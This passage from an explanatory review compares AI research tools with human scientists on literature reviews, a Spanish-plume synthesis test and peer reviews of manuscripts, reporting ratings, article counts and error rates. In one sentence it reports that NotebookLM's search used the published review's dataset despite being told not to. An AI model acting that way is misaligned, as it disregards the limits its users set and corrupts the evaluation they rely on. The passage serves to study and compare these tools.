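| Quality | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Implied win rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% |
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% |
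| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 22% |

These percentages are approximate. If GPT-5.2 won 22% of its matches against human drafts, the overall rate, which includes weaker systems, should be below 22%, but it is 23%.

GPT-5.2 came close to the human drafts on support for claims but was far behind on suggesting what to study next. The result on support for claims is less certain, because raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time there, compared with 86% on overall usefulness.

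Two systems built to write research reports, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, did better in an additional test on some of the topics. Their overall ratings imply that they would win about 39% and 35% of comparisons with human drafts, respectively. *LitReview Arena* didn't test OpenScholar, but this result is the most relevant to it because OpenScholar is also a specialised system.

The paper doesn't report who wrote the human drafts or how long the writing took. If the drafts came from the published surveys that supplied the topics, the AI systems were being compared with work that had probably taken months, and raters who knew the field might have recognised a well-known survey even without the authors' names. Either possibility would make the human lead less surprising.

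### Newer tools against a 102-article review

Al Kalbani, McGuire and three co-authors tested six tools in July and August 2026 against a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Three were the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and two were Codex and Claude Code, coding agents that work on the user's computer. The sixth was NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. The researchers excluded NotebookLM's search because it had used the review's dataset despite being told not to.

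They then counted how many of the review's 102 articles the other five could find, and let the two coding agents try again with a university library login.

| Tool | Articles found at first | Articles found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | Not tested |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles at first. Gemini reported another 19 but didn't name them. Both paywalls and blocks on automated requests kept tools from finding articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex, which the site didn't block, found eight. OpenScholar searches its own stored collection, so it mostly avoids such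 blocks, but it can't get past paywalls. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on AI tools for academic search, concludes that current evidence doesn't show any tool to be better than conventional library search for general use.

Al Kalbani and colleagues next gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles, so that access no longer mattered. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth. But Codex also classed 79% of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing as in-depth, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A tool that makes this mistake will overstate how much research there is on a topic, and it may cite a paper for something the paper only mentions. One of OpenScholar's raters similarly complained that it cited theoretical sources for experimental techniques.

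Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts on severe storms scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one. Expert A had led the published review, while expert B had no part in it. Both also co-authored the new study.

| Score | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: accuracy | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Expert A: insight | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
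| Expert B: accuracy | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Expert B: insight | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The researchers conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Expert B's scores fit that description better than expert A's, which included a good mark of 4.2 for Claude Code's insight. The two experts gave exactly the same score only 24% of the time and disagreed about which tool was best. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt penalised unsupported statements but never asked for interpretation, which may also have limited the tools.

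The experts found errors that a quick reading would miss. NotebookLM attributed a quotation to a paper when the sentence came from a referee's comments on the manuscript. One synthesis repeated an error from several of the articles, describing the plume as a warm, moist layer when the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. An automatic citation checker would have accepted this description because published papers support it.

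The experts didn't score a human-written text in the same way, so this test has no win rate to compare with OpenScholar's. It shows where newer tools fall short of a specialist's standards, but not whether they would beat a scientist who had an hour to write an answer.

### Editors preferred AI peer reviews

King and Worthington tested a different kind of scientific writing, peer reviews of manuscripts. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback before they submit to a journal. It pays reviewers well, asks for at least a page and a half of comments, and tells reviewers that good reviews will probably lead to more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

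The study covered 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that, for the version with web search, GPT-5.5 picked the AI review in 132 pairs and the human review in none. In the other two pairs, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. King and Worthington report on the study's web page that AI reviews ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the aspect of the review.

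An AI judge's verdict needs caution here, because on *LitReview Arena* an LLM judge gave the human drafts an overall rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490, even though the experts had put the human drafts first. King and Worthington took precautions against this kind of bias. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when the human ones were rewritten in an AI style, and when only reviews of similar length were compared.

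The human verdicts are fewer but more informative. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. If the judgements were independent, the true share could be from about 70% to 95%. The editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI. They also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was correct, much like an OpenScholar rater who didn't open the cited papers.

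King and Worthington addressed this by checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). These AI reviews came from the version without web search. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) adds that GPT-5.5, when given the full manuscript, still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

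In the blog post *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that few of the manuscripts were qualitative and that the editors may not have been specialists in the manuscripts' topics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a design that would meet the second objection, in which scientists from each paper's own field assessed every human and AI comment for correctness, significance and evidence. King and Worthington also helped create and run rapidPeer, a conflict of interest they disclosed.

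Other studies of peer review are less one-sided. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

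Reviewing a manuscript probably suits AI better than synthesising a literature. The model is given the whole text it has to discuss, so it doesn't have to find papers or decide which ones matter. A good review can also be a list of separate comments. Mistakes do less harm too, because the author knows the manuscript and can ignore a wrong criticism, while someone who asks OpenScholar about an unfamiliar topic can't easily spot a mistake.

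### Which differences could explain the conflicting verdicts?

The table compares the four studies that involved human-written work. In the Spanish plume test, the published review served as a standard, and the experts didn't score it.

| Study | Who wrote the human text | Time spent writing | Did anyone check facts? | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | Doctoral students and postdocs | About an hour | Raters didn't have to | Short answer to a question | Raters preferred AI in 51% (OS-8B) or 70% (OS-GPT4o) of comparisons |
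| AI research surveys | Not identified | Not reported | Raters could look up sources | Full literature review | AI won 23% of decided comparisons |
| Spanish plume | Three specialists | Not reported | One expert checked quotations | Synthesis of 102 articles | Largely accurate, limited insight |
| Peer reviews | Well-paid outside experts | Not reported | Separate check against the manuscripts | Report on one manuscript | Editors chose AI in 26 of 30 cases |

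The difference in task is a more likely reason that OpenScholar won and the systems on *LitReview Arena* lost. The age of the AI models can't explain it, because the losing systems were newer. A short answer can win by including more relevant papers and points, but a full review also has to organise a field and identify what is missing from it. On *LitReview Arena*, the ranking for overall usefulness correlated more strongly with structure (0.99) and research suggestions (0.96) than with coverage (0.90). These differences are only suggestive because there were so few systems, but they fit the Spanish plume experts' complaint about insight.

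Long AI reviews can also look better than they are. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes SurveyBench, a test that scores a review's content and then checks whether a language model can answer questions using the review. The DeepResearch system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 on topic-specific questions. A rival system scored slightly lower for content (4.20) but higher on those questions (3.19).

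The quality of the human text probably also matters. An answer that a scientist wrote in an hour is easier to beat than a widely cited survey. But this can't be the whole explanation, because rapidPeer's reviewers were well paid and carefully chosen, and the editors still preferred the AI. Giving the AI everything it needs to read isn't enough either. The tools in the Spanish plume test had all 102 articles and still often misjudged which ones were important, a problem that hardly arises with a single manuscript.

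Fact-checking doesn't explain the pattern either. The AI peer reviews had fewer errors than the human ones, and GPT-5.2 came closest to the human drafts on support for claims, so checking facts might help a newer AI system in a comparison with people. These results are weak evidence about OS-8B and OS-GPT4o, which used older models and made serious errors in some of their published answers.
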